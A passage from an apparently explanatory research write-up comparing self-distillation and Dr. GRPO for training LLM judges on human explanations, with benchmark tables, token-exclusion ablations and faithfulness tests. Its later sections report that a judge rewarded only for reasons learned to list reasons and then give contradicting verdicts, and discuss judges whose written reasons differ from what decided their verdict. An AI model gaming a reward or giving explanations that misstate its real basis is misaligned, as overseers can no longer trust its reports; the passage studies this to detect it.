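Hong and colleagues compared self-distillation with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, using a verdict-only reward. They also tried other ways of leaving out 70% of the tokens. The table gives average accuracy on RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, neither of which supplied training data:

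| Training | 4B judge | 30B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO, verdict reward | 76.14 | 80.31 |
| Self-distillation on all tokens | 77.70 | 80.17 |
| Without the tokens with the highest entropy shift | 79.04 | 82.50 |
| Without the tokens with the lowest entropy shift | 78.35 | 79.23 |
| Without the tokens where entropy changed least | 77.73 | 79.73 |
| Without a random 70% | 77.80 | 79.55 |
| Without the tokens where the student was most certain | 77.53 | 79.57 |
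| Without the tokens where the teacher was most certain | 77.50 | 78.61 |

For the 30B judge, self-distillation on all tokens was no better overall than Dr. GRPO. It did better on chat and factual accuracy but worse on RewardBench 2's maths and safety questions. Leaving out the tokens with the highest shift raised the average by 2.3 points, while every other selection lowered it. Training on fewer tokens therefore doesn't explain the gain, and the direction of the shift matters.

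The evidence from the 4B judge is less clear. Leaving out the tokens with the lowest shift also did better than training on all tokens, even though it kept the tokens where the explanation narrowed the choice most. The gap between leaving out the lowest-shift tokens and leaving out the highest-shift tokens was only 0.7 points, compared with 3.3 for the larger judge.

Leaving out 70%, the largest share the researchers tried, gave the best average for both judges. Leaving out 30% or 50% improved the 30B judge by only about half a point. If the researchers chose 70% after seeing these benchmark results, the reported gain is probably a little too high.

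Self-distillation differed from Dr. GRPO both in its training method and in using the human explanations. Comparing the two shows that the explanations are worth using, but not that self-distillation is the best way to use them. The reward for matching reasons is a more relevant comparison. On RM-Bench, the 30B judge trained with that reward scored 87.1 and the self-distilled judge without the highest-shift tokens scored 87.8, both about two points above their own verdict-only baselines. The two experiments used different versions of Qwen3 and different settings, so they don't show that either method is better.

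Hong and colleagues also used their judges to pick the best of eight answers to creative-writing prompts. Claude Sonnet 5 then compared the chosen answers with reference answers. The win rate was 55.6% for the Dr. GRPO judge, 61.2% for self-distillation on all tokens and 63.2% for self-distillation that excluded the highest-shift tokens. Most of the gain therefore came from self-distillation rather than from excluding those tokens.

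Longer explanations didn't help. The 4B judge's average fell from 79.04 to 77.65 when detailed rubrics by Claude Opus 4.8 replaced the annotators' sentences. The researchers suggest that the rubrics included criteria that hadn't decided the human preference. A short explanation of the deciding fault may therefore be a better target than a thorough one.

### Whether the gain comes from less memorisation

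Hong and colleagues say that narrowed choices encourage "memorization" of a particular phrase, while widened choices promote understanding of the criterion. The evidence for this interpretation is indirect. Accuracy on outside data improved, and the judge named a wider range of criteria. When the researchers grouped criteria with similar meanings, the judge trained without the highest-shift tokens used 4 to 26 more groups than the one trained on all tokens, depending on how strict the grouping was.

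Memorisation is a plausible explanation, since a judge trained three times on the same records could memorise which fault each annotator happened to name. But the selection may also help by keeping the judge from settling on one criterion too early, which would improve accuracy and variety even if the judge had memorised nothing.

A more direct test would compare how well the judge fits the teacher on training records and on new ones. If memorisation is the problem, training on all tokens should produce a larger gap between the two, especially where the judge names a criterion.

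### Good reasons may not be the ones that decide

A judge can give the same reasons as a person and still base its verdict on something else. For example, it might reject a summary for its length but write that the problem is a missing price. A reward for matching reasons can't detect this. Self-distillation has the same weakness, because it trains the student to write what the teacher would write, regardless of what led the student to its verdict.

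In the experiment that rewarded only the reasons, the judge learned to list reasons and then gave verdicts that contradicted them, so this concern is realistic. Rewarding the verdict as well makes both parts correct more often, but it doesn't force the verdict to depend on the reasons.

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, argue that agreement with a reference explanation isn't a good test of whether a judge's reasons support its verdict. A judge may give a valid reason that the reference lacks, or resemble the reference while making unsupported claims. Their method, DeCert, uses other models to check whether each claim is true, whether the reasons cover the important differences, and whether they are enough to justify the verdict. They then train the judge by DPO, including on pairs in which both verdicts are correct. Adding those pairs raised the judge's score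 for matching human reasons from 0.22 to 0.26, although it had never trained on human explanations. The drawback is that the judge now depends on what the checking models treat as important.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether the judges' explanations change when the evidence does. In 1,000 pairs, they edited one response to add or remove an important fault. The share of explanations that changed accordingly rose from 64.5% to 88.9% for a Llama judge and from 87.2% to 93.4% for a Qwen judge. This test is harder than matching a fixed list, because a judge that always reports a missing price would fail when the price is present. But they acknowledge that it doesn't show whether the explanation reflects how the judge reached its decision.

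To test that, a developer could keep the summary the same but change the judge's reasons partway through a judgement, for example by replacing "It leaves out the price" with "It gives the price", and then let the judge finish. If the verdict stays the same, it didn't depend on that reason. If the verdict changes, the written reason can affect it, but the judge may still have written that reason because the summary was short. So the developer would also have to change the summary's length and content separately, as in the tests for surface cues.
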